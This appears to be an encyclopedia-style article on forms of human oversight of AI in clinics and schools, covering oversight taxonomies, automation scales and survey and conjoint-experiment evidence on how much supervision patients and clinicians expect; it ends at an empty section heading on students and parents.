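# Human oversight of AI in clinics and schools: how much monitoring people expect

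## Forms and levels of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise an AI system and have the knowledge, authority and time to correct it. Clinics use AI to read scans and photographs, suggest diagnoses, draft prescriptions and talk with patients about their mental health. Schools use it to choose exercises, answer pupils' questions and grade essays. The output often reaches someone who cannot easily judge it alone, such as a patient or a child, so it matters how closely a professional supervises the software. Oversight can range from a doctor or teacher approving every output to no supervision.

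The same AI program can be used with more or less human supervision. For example, one program classifies a photograph of a patient's skin lesion as benign or malignant. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal article on European data-protection law, uses such a program as its example of AI that assists a health professional, who can look at both the photograph and the classification and then makes the diagnosis. A clinic could send the program's answer to a dermatologist or straight to the patient's phone. Supervision can also vary for an AI tutor, such as a chatbot that helps a pupil with fractions.

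### Gates and switches

Writers on AI commonly describe a human supervisor as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use these phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux note that computer scientists have applied "human in the loop" both to an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly prompts for labels and to a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux replace the metaphor with a causal question: would the system produce an output if this person did nothing?

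A person is in the loop if the process cannot continue until they act, which is why Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. Prior approval works this way. The skin program sends its classification to a dermatologist, who must act on it before the patient hears anything. The AI tutor drafts a reply, and the pupil sees it only after a teacher sends it.

A person is on the loop if the system would produce its output without the person's involvement, but the person can prevent, change or override it. The clearest case is live monitoring, where a person watches the system and can step in before an output takes effect. The skin program's result goes into the patient's record after an hour unless the dermatologist, who sees the results come in, stops it. The tutor's replies go out after a delay of a few seconds, during which a teacher at a screen can hold one back or rewrite it.

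Prior approval and live monitoring can look the same in a single case. When a dermatologist overrules the program, the patient's result depends on her action under either arrangement. They differ when she does not act, because prior approval requires her to clear every output before it is released, while live monitoring lets outputs go out unless she changes them. If she falls ill, patients wait in a growing queue under prior approval but receive unchecked results under live monitoring.

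An overseer who lets an AI output pass has not changed it. Baum and Laux still see a purpose in the oversight, because the overseer would have stopped a bad output, and much of good supervision is being ready to do so.

The form of human oversight can also vary between decisions made by the same system. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Similarly, a dermatologist might have to approve an AI's diagnoses, while the AI orders the waiting list unless the dermatologist overrides it. Oversight can also differ from patient to patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes a medical AI that acts alone on some cases and only assists on others. Saying that a product has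 "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying which decisions and cases wait for that human.

### Live, afterwards and in advance

A person on the loop does not have to be watching when the system acts. Baum and Laux distinguish between correcting a system live (synchronous), after the fact (asynchronous) and in advance (anticipatory).

In after-the-fact review, people read logs or samples later and correct the system's future behaviour. A dermatologist might compare last month's classifications with the biopsy results and ask the supplier to adjust the program. A teacher might read an AI tutor's chats on Friday and report that it keeps giving away answers. Such review corrects a system only if someone acts on the findings. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed a real case for three months. Eight tutors of a university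 statistics course read anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, looked for undesired behaviour by the assistant and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The team used this feedback to update the model only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students.

Supervision is live in Baum and Laux's sense if the supervisor can still change the AI's decision before it takes effect, even if days have passed. Suppose an AI grades essays on Monday and the school releases those grades on Friday unless the teacher changes them. A teacher who reads the grades on Thursday is monitoring live. If she first reads them the following Monday, she is reviewing after the fact.

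With advance limits, people decide beforehand what the system may do and revise those limits based on its record. A clinic might let the skin program clear only lesions with a very low risk score, in adults with no history of skin cancer, and adjust the cut-off as results accumulate. A school might bar the tutor from giving full solutions before a pupil has made an attempt. Because every design choice constrains later behaviour, Baum and Laux set three conditions to distinguish advance limits from ordinary design. The limits must govern a system already in service, they must fit a particular place of use, and, most importantly, people must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits in response. A filter that nobody can revisit once the tutor is in use counts as design.

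A supervisor who reviews decisions live or after the fact judges whether a given decision was acceptable, whereas one who sets limits in advance judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. Baum and Laux expect advance limits to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to review each action, though they leave the full argument to later work. However, neither advance limits nor after-the-fact review gives the supervisor a say in a particular decision as it happens. If the skin program stays within its limits but tells a patient that a melanoma is harmless, a review that later finds the mistake may protect the next patient, but it comes after this patient has gone home.

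In autonomous operation, an output takes effect without anyone approving or watching that case. For example, a patient photographs a mole at home and reads the result, or a pupil chats with an AI tutor at night. The term applies to the single case, so clinics and schools can still review the system's logs and set limits on it. They can also arrange for escalation, where the system hands a case to a person because a rule requires it, the system flags the case, or the user asks. The skin program might pass on every blurred photograph, and the tutor might alert a teacher when a pupil fails the same exercise four times.

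### When a sign-off counts as oversight

Baum and Laux define "human oversight" with statutory duties in mind, and their definition requires more than having a human in or on the loop. The overseer must be systematically prepared for the role and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. They concede that nobody has a firm measure of "substantially", since there is no ground truth for what is safe enough.

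Under this definition, oversight is always work on the loop, so a routine sign-off is a gate but not yet oversight. For example, a dermatologist who must click "approve" under every photograph is a gate because the program cannot proceed without her, but if she clicks without looking, she protects no one. A colleague who approves nothing but watches the results attentively and can stop a bad one may protect the patient better.

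In ordinary usage, human oversight includes approving or editing what an AI produces. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* assigns an "oversight model" to each level. For software that gives advice, the model is active review before action, meaning that a dentist approves or rejects each output. In *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword*, the education website Getting Smart uses "human in the loop" for teachers who edit AI-written comments, lesson plans and quizzes. In *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of personalised tasks for middle-school pupils, the teacher in the loop chooses what to use a language model for and how much control to give it, which comes close to setting limits in advance. Survey questions also tend to follow everyday usage, describing a doctor's or teacher's approval of AI output as oversight.

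The disagreement is partly about words. Baum and Laux propose clearer terms and don't claim to describe how people talk. They accept that one person can both approve each output and oversee the system that produces it, but this worries them. A person whose action keeps the process running is part of it, so they may lack the distance to criticise it. They are also open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A patient who wants a doctor to sign off on the skin program's answer presumably wants the doctor to look at the mole as well. People using the everyday word assume this check, while Baum and Laux make it a separate requirement. Whether a reviewer meets it depends on things like time and information, which can't be judged from a signature.

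Oversight also depends on whether the reviewer can still reach a judgement without the system. Baum and Laux treat this as a second dimension, independent of gates and switches. In what they call a complementary arrangement, the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. For example, a radiologist sees the regions that an AI has flagged on a mammogram, but also reads the image and knows the patient's history. In a hybrid arrangement, the person's judgement could not have the same content without the system. Their example is an intensive-care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictive models have reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She can override any alert, but her judgement in doing so comes partly from the system she is reviewing. The difference is one of degree, and it can shift over time even if the formal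 arrangement stays the same.

### Scales of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents the most influential scale of automation, which has ten levels. The paper was written to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts without regard to any human. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

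The move from level 5 to level 6 is one of nine steps on the scale. Baum and Laux point out that ranking levels by degree makes this step look like any other, even though it changes the person's role from approving the program's action to stopping it. If the dermatologist never opens the message with the skin program's result, the patient gets no result at level 5 but gets the program's result at level 6. A busy clinic that moves from level 5 to level 6 therefore changes what happens in every case its staff do not reach.

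Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed a different level of automation at each. For example, a program could fully automate the analysis of a skin photograph and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor. Later scales for medicine and education have mostly kept the idea of ordered levels, and several take theirs from the car industry's scale for self-driving.

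Bitterman and colleagues (2020), in *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, proposed five levels of autonomy because they thought the usual split between assistive and autonomous software was too coarse for judging risk. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists the levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system's level depends on who is responsible for monitoring a medical event and responding to it, whether a clinician is available as a backup, and how specific the medical field, health system and patient population are. One implication is that responsibility moves from the doctor to the designer as automation increases. *When Doctors and AI Interact* doubts that the levels can support this conclusion, because medical algorithms depend on the many people who helped define their instructions, which makes it hard to say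 what "autonomy" means for them.

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the set of codes US physicians use to report their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software by the kind of output it produces. Assistive software supplies relevant data without a score or a conclusion, for example by outlining a suspicious patch on a photograph. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches a clinical interpretation without a physician's involvement, and this class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must decide whether to implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, there must be a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician intervenes.

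The AMA classes a skin program that diagnoses melanoma and recommends an excision as "autonomous" even if nothing happens until a doctor agrees, because it applies "automatically" only to how the program gets from input to output. A patient who hears that a clinic uses autonomous AI will probably not imagine a program that needs a doctor's agreement. An earlier version, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, described Level III only as management that a physician must take the initiative to contest. The current text adds that physicians should review the software's performance, typically over multiple interventions, which is a form of after-the-fact review. The CPT Editorial Panel has accepted 43 codes classified in this way, up from one when it introduced the taxonomy in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to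 keep pace with tech*.

For psychotherapy, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, describe three stages, using insomnia treatment as an example. An assistive model collects the patient's sleep diary before the session. A collaborative model drafts a summary of the diary and a new sleep schedule, which the therapist reviews and adapts before discussing it with the patient. A fully autonomous model delivers the whole course of therapy. The middle stage, which they label "human in the loop", also includes a chatbot that conducts a structured intervention semi-independently while a provider monitors the conversation and takes over as needed. The label therefore covers both a therapist who edits every message before it is sent and one who watches the chat and can step in, although these give the patient quite different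 assurances.

The classroom scale comes from Inge Molenaar, an education researcher at Radboud University. She set it out in a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2021) and presented it again in a 2022 article as part of a common language for researchers, teachers, companies and policymakers. At level 0 the teacher organises all learning without technology. At level 1 the software informs the teacher, for instance through a dashboard of pupils' progress, but controls nothing. At level 2 it takes over specific tasks, such as picking each pupil's next problem, while the teacher monitors it fully. At level 3 it handles a broader set of tasks and notifies the teacher when a pupil is not progressing as expected, which is a form of escalation. At level 4 the software needs monitoring only in special situations, as long as it stays within one subject. At level 5 it takes over the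 teacher's role entirely. Molenaar doubts that anyone should aim for full automation, and writes that it may never be appropriate in education or medicine.

Unlike the medical scales, her diagram shows the teacher's control and the monitoring required of the teacher declining separately. Hands on a tablet represent control, and eyes represent monitoring. At level 2, the teacher has handed over some tasks but must still monitor all of them.

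| Scale | Steps | What it measures | Where the gate gives way to a switch | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman and colleagues, medical AI | Five levels, from data presentation to full automation | Risk: who responds to a medical event, who stands by, how specific the field of use is | The names of the levels do not show it | Whether the backup clinician must approve or can only step in |
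| AMA, medical services | Three classes; the autonomous class has three levels | The kind of output, and for autonomous software the physician's part in acting on it | Between autonomous Levels I and II | Whether the physician has the time and knowledge to judge the output |
| Stade and colleagues, psychotherapy | Three stages: assistive, collaborative, fully autonomous | How much of the assessment and therapy the model handles | Inside the collaborative stage | Which form of supervision a collaborative system has |
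| Molenaar, classrooms | Six levels, 0 to 5 | Teacher control and teacher monitoring, shown separately | No level marks it | Approval of single outputs, such as one reply from a tutor |

All four scales arrange systems on a line, which suggests that more automation means less human control. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a systematic review, instead uses two axes, human control and computer automation, which form four quadrants. A highly automated AI tutor would rank high on both if its teacher could set its goals, inspect its reasoning and pause it at any time, while a simple rule-based quiz that nobody at the school can alter would rank low on both. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, goes further and calls for four separate descriptions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human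 input, and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and answers for the result. Four descriptions are too long for a label, but the last is the most informative about how closely people supervise a system, and a single number can hide that information.

### Overseeing the AI and watching its user

"Monitoring" can mean observing what the AI does or what a person does with it, and the same screen often shows both. In the OECD chapter, the teacher's dashboard first appears at level 1, where it shows which pupils are stuck, have finished or need extra instruction. At level 2, where software selects the exercises, the dashboard also becomes the teacher's main tool for checking the software. Molenaar's eyes represent monitoring of the technology, but a pupil who sees the teacher at the dashboard cannot tell whether the teacher is monitoring the software or the pupils.

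Chatbots increase this overlap because a chat contains both the machine's answers and everything the pupil typed. Ma et al. (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, apply Molenaar's levels to such chats and argue that control and information shift away from instructors when much of the learning happens in conversations they cannot easily observe. Their concern covers both the AI and the students, since an instructor who cannot see the chats knows neither how the AI behaves nor what help the students seek from it. The statistics course that Faas and colleagues studied kept oversight of the two more separate, because the tutors saw no student names and commented on the assistant's answers rather than on the students' questions. The students knew beforehand that tutors would review their conversations.

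Supervisors can use the same records to oversee an AI or to monitor its user, who in a clinic may be the patient or the clinician. A log of how often each dermatologist overrules the skin program can reveal weaknesses in the program, but a manager can also use it to rank the dermatologists. The purpose depends on whom or what the supervisor means to correct. A teacher who reads a chat to check whether the tutor explained fractions wrongly is overseeing the AI, while a teacher who reads it to check whether the pupil got the tutor to do the homework is monitoring the pupil.

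Some safeguards fall on both sides of this distinction. A school may want an AI tutor to alert an adult when a pupil writes about self-harm, but this works only if the software or a person checks everything pupils write.

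## What patients and clinicians expect

Most patients who answer surveys about medical AI want a doctor to have the final say, but how strongly they want it depends on how researchers ask. Nearly everyone says human oversight matters when asked about it directly. When people choose between appointments that differ in several ways, a doctor's involvement still strongly influences their choice, but a sufficiently accurate program can matter more.

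Few of the questions distinguish prior approval from live monitoring. Most are about who makes the diagnosis or whether a doctor is present, so the answers show how much people value a doctor's involvement more clearly than they show which form of oversight people want.

### Who should make the diagnosis

*Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues, 2021) reports answers from 229 patients who were awaiting a CT or MRI scan at University Hospital Cologne in early 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average comfort with AI in diagnosis was 3.90 if a doctor supervised it and 1.64 if no doctor did. The figures for planning treatment were almost the same. If the doctor and the AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 67% of patients said they would follow the doctor and 3% the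 AI, while a quarter were undecided. The paper also gives a figure of 96% for the doctor, which excludes patients who were undecided or didn't answer.

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. They asked patients to suppose an AI was about as accurate as doctors and to pick one of five ways of reaching a diagnosis.

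| Who makes the diagnosis | All patients | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Both, and doctors decide | 72.9% | 75.3% | 68.6% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Both, and the AI decides | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| AI alone | 4.4% | 2.6% | 7.7% |

Few patients wanted AI to replace the doctor, and only slightly more wanted no AI at all. Patients in the Global South chose AI alone three times as often as those in the Global North, but those who did were still a small minority. Hospital staff gave the questionnaires to whoever was willing to take part, and half the answers came from radiology departments, so the regional differences may partly reflect which hospitals and patients took part.

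A more recent survey seems to contradict these results. In November 2025, Kirchberger asked 524 US adults whom they would trust most with a complex diagnosis (*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 2026). Almost 63% chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 27% chose a doctor who diagnoses first and then uses AI to confirm the diagnosis, and 8% chose an AI that diagnoses first, with a doctor reviewing its diagnosis.

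The share who preferred a doctor without AI was 63% in one survey and under 7% in the other. This is weak evidence that opinion turned against AI between 2023 and 2025, because the questions were so different. Busch and colleagues told patients that the AI was as accurate as doctors, while Kirchberger did not say how accurate it was and asked about a complex case. He also asked which arrangement people would trust most, and someone who trusts an unaided doctor most may still be content for the doctor to use AI. The respondents also differed, as Kirchberger's came from a commercial online panel and two-thirds of them were men.

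Kirchberger's least popular option, in which the AI goes first, is close to how prior approval usually works. Respondents preferred the reverse order by more than three to one, possibly because they doubt that doctors would check the AI's answer properly. About 81% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely on AI without questioning its results, a tendency known as automation bias. Nearly 94% said that a doctor's formal training in the limits of AI was essential or very important to their trust. Kirchberger did not ask people why they preferred one diagnostic arrangement over another, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the idea that patients want a doctor to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

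People with cancer give similar answers. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 studies with 2,114 patients. Nine of the studies covered preferences between AI alone, a doctor alone and a doctor using AI, and most patients preferred the doctor using AI. In one study of melanoma patients, 166 of 199 preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by either a doctor or an AI alone. However, in six of the nine studies, some patients would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate than doctors. Patients often trusted the AI because a doctor endorsed it. Fewer than 5% of the patients had metastatic cancer, so the review provides little evidence about what the most seriously ill expect.

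*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes interviews that Mikkelsen and colleagues held with ten patients in northern Denmark. The patients highly trusted their general practitioners and were willing to share their health data with an AI that supported the practitioner, but not with one that replaced the practitioner.

### How illness and task change the answer

Patients in Cologne accepted AI less readily for more serious illnesses. Lennartz and colleagues found an average acceptance of 3.77 out of 5 for mild diseases, 3.29 for moderate and 2.97 for severe. These ratings were for using AI at all, so they do not directly show that patients want closer supervision for severe diseases. That is reasonable to infer, though, because the same patients were much more comfortable with AI when it was supervised.

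Busch and colleagues found a wider spread of opinion. About 11% of their patients rejected AI for any disease, 28% would accept it only for minor illnesses such as a cold, 27% for illnesses up to moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34% even for severe ones such as cancer. Half of the patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with about a quarter of those in very poor health. Busch and colleagues suggest that people become more cautious as AI becomes more likely to play a part in their own care, but they also mention other explanations, such as depression and bad experiences with earlier treatment.

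It is less clear that disease severity matters when people weigh it against other factors. An earlier study of 2,675 patients by Robertson and colleagues, which Busch and colleagues cite, found no significant preference for or against AI based on severity.

The kind of task also matters. The most detailed figures come from Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells software and reference works to hospitals and has an interest in how people see medical AI. Its *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* lists the share of patients who said they were "totally comfortable" with AI doing various tasks completely on its own.

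| Task done by AI on its own | All patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| Taking notes and documenting visits | 73% | 78% | 69% |
| Renewing or prescribing medication | 69% | 76% | 62% |
| Answering patients' emails | 63% | 76% | 50% |
| Interpreting images such as X-rays | 59% | 71% | 47% |
| Prescribing after a new diagnosis | 52% | 63% | 41% |
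| Making a diagnosis and recommending treatment | 48% | 61% | 36% |

Patients are less comfortable with AI as the task moves from paperwork towards clinical judgement. Of the two prescribing tasks, they were more comfortable with the one that includes renewals than with prescribing for a new diagnosis. The 48% comfort figure for diagnosis and treatment is compatible with the 4.4% of patients who chose AI alone in the 43-country survey, because a patient could be comfortable with an AI diagnosis and still choose a doctor if one is available.

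Patients want to be able to reach a person even when AI handles only administrative work. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software and AI agents, surveyed more than 3,200 patients in eight countries. According to BenefitsPRO, a trade publication, 89% said a clear way to escalate to a human was essential for trusting AI with administrative support, and 90% said the same of medical support. Nine in ten also wanted the right to opt out of AI-driven clinical recommendations. These patients were asking for a person they could reach when something went wrong, such as an appointment booking, rather than for constant supervision of the AI.

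There is much less evidence about mental health chatbots. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that asked people to choose between hypothetical health technologies. Only three covered mental health, and all three surveyed members of the public, who may never have used such a chatbot. Studies of other patients have mixed results. Lennartz and colleagues found the widest gap between doctors and AI when they asked who could relieve patients' worries and anxieties, with doctors rated 4.15 and AI 2.16. But in a later study included in the cancer review, patients rated a chatbot's answers slightly higher for empathy than specialists' answers.

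Neither result shows whether someone confiding in a chatbot wants a therapist to supervise it. A supervising therapist would see what the patient has written, so the patient may want the protection but not want the therapist to read the conversation. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 53% of patients worried that AI would compromise the protection of their personal data, and conversations about mental health are among the most sensitive data patients produce.

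### What clinicians want

Researchers have questioned the public more often than clinicians. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, 16 of the 27 studies had participants from the public and seven had health professionals.

Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 health workers in Kenya, mostly nurses and clinical officers, who had used an AI system that recommends care for newborn babies. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes the system, which requires prior approval, meaning a health worker must acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation before going on. Twenty-six of the workers rated human oversight as very or extremely important. Of the 33, 17 chose becoming too dependent on AI as their main concern about it, and ten chose inaccurate recommendations.

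They had some reason to be cautious. Two specialists in newborn care reviewed the system's recommendations in 118 cases, with a third settling disagreements, and rated 75% correct, 15% partially correct and 10% incorrect. Most errors in the cases with complicated doses involved adjusting for the weight of extremely premature babies. Even so, 30 of the 33 health workers found the system useful. None had worked with AI before, so they were judging oversight from experience with one closely supervised tool. We can't tell from their answers whether they would accept lighter supervision of a system with a better record.

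*Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) reports on online workshops with 11 patients and six health professionals, held as part of a European project. It identifies human oversight, including human review of the AI's output, as one of five main themes. The organisers had put human autonomy and AI decision-making on the agenda, so the subject was likely to come up. Still, the workshops suggest that patients and professionals can both expect human oversight.

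Clinicians also hope that AI will save them time. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 61% of doctors and nurses said that generative AI was letting them spend more time on patient care. Carefully reviewing each output uses up some of that time, so clinicians have to trade time savings against oversight. Asking them how important oversight is does not reveal this trade-off.

### Choosing a visit for a rash

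Conjoint experiments are designed to reveal such trade-offs. People choose between options whose features vary at random, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) used this method with 3,000 US adults in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They registered their plan in advance and ran the survey between 11 December 2024 and 1 January 2025.

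Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a nearby medical facility photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent then saw six pairs of hypothetical visits, all using AI and costing the same. For each pair, they chose the visit they preferred and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Together they judged 36,000 visits.

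The visits differed in six features, which appeared in random order: the AI's performance, whether a clinician was present, what was known about the AI's training data, and whether the AI had approval from each of three bodies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic and the local hospital. The Mayo Clinic, a well-known American medical centre, stood in for a national body that would test medical AI.

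Bracic and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect for each feature. This is the change in the chance that people choose a visit when that feature changes from its baseline, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

| Feature of the visit | Baseline | Effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
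| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| Representative training data | No information on the data | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
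| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |

The paper reports that including a clinician made people "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit, but the figure is in percentage points. Respondents picked one visit from each pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. About half the visits included a clinician, so respondents chose roughly 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without one.

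A clinician's presence mattered more than any single form of approval. It mattered about as much as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one, and the difference between the two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. The trust ratings followed much the same pattern, except that practitioner-level performance raised trust more than a clinician's presence did. When respondents explained their first choice in their own words, 26% mentioned the AI's performance and 23% mentioned the clinician.

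Women trusted the AI visits less than men did overall, but gave the individual features similar weight. Men and women may therefore want similar safeguards, despite the gap between them in the Wolters Kluwer figures.

Respondents gave the least weight to certification by the local hospital. Bracic and colleagues point out that a local check can show whether an AI works well where patients will encounter it, so patients may undervalue a useful safeguard. *Cautious optimism* reports a smaller study in which Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) questioned 20 British participants, most of them from minority or marginalised groups. They used the example of an emergency-department system whose preliminary findings a practitioner approves, amends or rejects. Even with that review, participants placed responsibility for dealing with harm mainly with regulators, though they saw it as shared.

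### What a clinician's presence is worth

Adding the effects from the rash experiment gives a rough score for a whole visit. The scores below start from a visit with no clinician, no approval and an AI that is worse than a general practitioner.

| Visit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, no clinician | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, with a clinician | 19.1 + 18.4 | 37.5 |
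| AI better than a specialist with FDA approval, no clinician | 32.5 + 11.1 | 43.6 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner with FDA approval, with a clinician | 19.1 + 11.1 + 18.4 | 48.6 |

A visit with a clinician and a competent AI scores 5 points higher than a visit with an outstanding AI alone. If only the outstanding AI has federal approval, the visit without a clinician scores about 6 points higher. If both AIs have approval, the visit with a clinician is again 5 points ahead. The visit without a clinician therefore scores higher only when its AI performs much better and has an official approval that the other AI lacks.

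Bracic and colleagues mention an AI tool that the FDA has already cleared to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, autonomously. Technicians operate it with no specialist present. It is unclear whether patients would see it as better than a specialist, because clinics rarely tell them how well an AI performs.

The sums are correct only if each feature adds the same amount whatever the others are. The study did not test this, and it could easily be false. The clinician's 18.4 points are an average over visits with good and bad AI. If people want a clinician mainly to catch a bad AI's mistakes, the clinician will add less beside a good one. If the clinician adds fewer than 13.4 points beside a practitioner-level AI, the better-than-specialist AI would score higher even without approval. People might also care more about federal approval when no clinician is there, which would raise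 the score of an approved AI used alone.

A clinician can be present without checking the AI. Respondents read only "Clinician present during the visit", followed by yes or no. Bracic and colleagues meant this to stand for a human in the loop, but a respondent could have pictured someone who examines the rash, explains the result or is just reassuring to have in the room. At least 100 respondents mentioned ease or comfort when explaining their first choice. The 18.4 points may therefore include much that is unrelated to oversight. They don't measure how much patients would value a dermatologist who approves the AI's answer from another building and never meets them.

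### When the AI is already as good as a doctor

A conjoint experiment in Singapore seems to give the opposite ranking. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked 596 people to imagine being admitted to hospital and choose between three AI systems that would support their diagnosis or treatment. They then calculated each feature's share of the total influence on people's choices. Whether the doctor or the AI system bore responsibility accounted for 31.5%, how well the AI's suggestions could be explained for 27.7%, and testing for discrimination for 15.9%. The quality of the suggestions accounted for only about 9%, slightly less than the severity of the illnesses for which the hospital used the system.

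The range of AI quality respondents saw probably explains much of the difference. In Singapore, the worst AI they saw was as good as a doctor and the best was much better. The American respondents also saw AI that was worse than a general practitioner, and avoiding it accounts for most of the effect of performance. Going from practitioner-level to better-than-specialist AI adds 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 for a clinician's presence. In both countries, a doctor's role mattered more than extra accuracy once the AI was at least as good as an ordinary doctor.

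Whether a doctor is responsible for a decision is separate from whether the doctor is in the room. Responsibility gives patients someone to hold to account, but it doesn't guarantee that the doctor examined the AI's suggestion. Toh and colleagues adapted their survey from an earlier Danish experiment by Ploug and colleagues. The doctor's final responsibility for treatment also ranked first in that experiment, followed by explanation and testing for discrimination.

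In the wider research, the leading concern is most often how well the technology works. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 uses of AI in health care and found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17. As with the comparison between Singapore and the United States, this count should be read with caution, since a feature can look more important simply because researchers offered a wider range of values for it.

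### Why direct questions and choices give different answers

Patients in the Salesforce survey could say that access to a human was essential and demand a right to opt out without accepting a slower or less accurate service in return. In the rash experiment, the visit with a clinician often came with a weaker AI or without federal approval, so participants had to decide which features mattered more to them.

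Direct questions can also leave people to imagine how good the AI is. Someone who pictures an unreliable program has good reason to want a doctor to check it. Bracic and colleagues described the AI's performance in every visit, which removes some of that reason. Even with direct questions, answers depend on the accuracy described. In the 43-country survey, 43% of patients agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, but only 4.4% chose AI alone when it was as accurate as doctors. In that case, giving up the doctor would not get patients a more accurate decision, so even a slight preference for a human is enough to decide their answer.

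The percentages also measure different things. The 90% in the Salesforce survey is a share of people, while the 18.4 points in the rash experiment are the average effect of having a clinician on which visit people chose. That average could come from nearly everyone leaning mildly towards the clinician, or from about 37% of people always choosing the visit with a clinician while the rest ignore the clinician altogether. (The 37% is twice the measured effect because in about half the pairs both visits had a clinician or neither did, so a preference for a clinician couldn't affect the choice.) A clinic that removed the clinician would mildly disappoint most patients in the first case and might lose a third of them in the second.

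The rash experiment offered only visits that used AI and forced respondents to choose one, so a person who would refuse both still counted as preferring one. At least 100 respondents expressed opposition to AI when explaining their first choice. The choices were also hypothetical and concerned a rash with moderate risk. Patients may be less willing to give up a clinician when AI is used to check for cancer.

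All visits in the experiment also cost the same, and none involved the longer wait or journey that many patients face to see a clinician. Bracic and colleagues warn that a strong preference for clinicians limits how far AI can extend care to places that have few of them. A patient in such a place may have to choose between having an AI alone read the photograph and seeing a dermatologist several weeks later. The experiment did not measure how long patients would wait to have a clinician in the room.

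## What students, parents and teachers expect

Parents, pupils and teachers generally want a person to stay in charge when schools use AI, but they agree less about who that person should be. Parents want to know what their child does with a chatbot, older pupils want a say, and teachers want to keep people involved in marking and feedback. Many survey questions also don't specify whether the adult is supposed to check the AI or watch the child.

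### Pupil, teacher and parent

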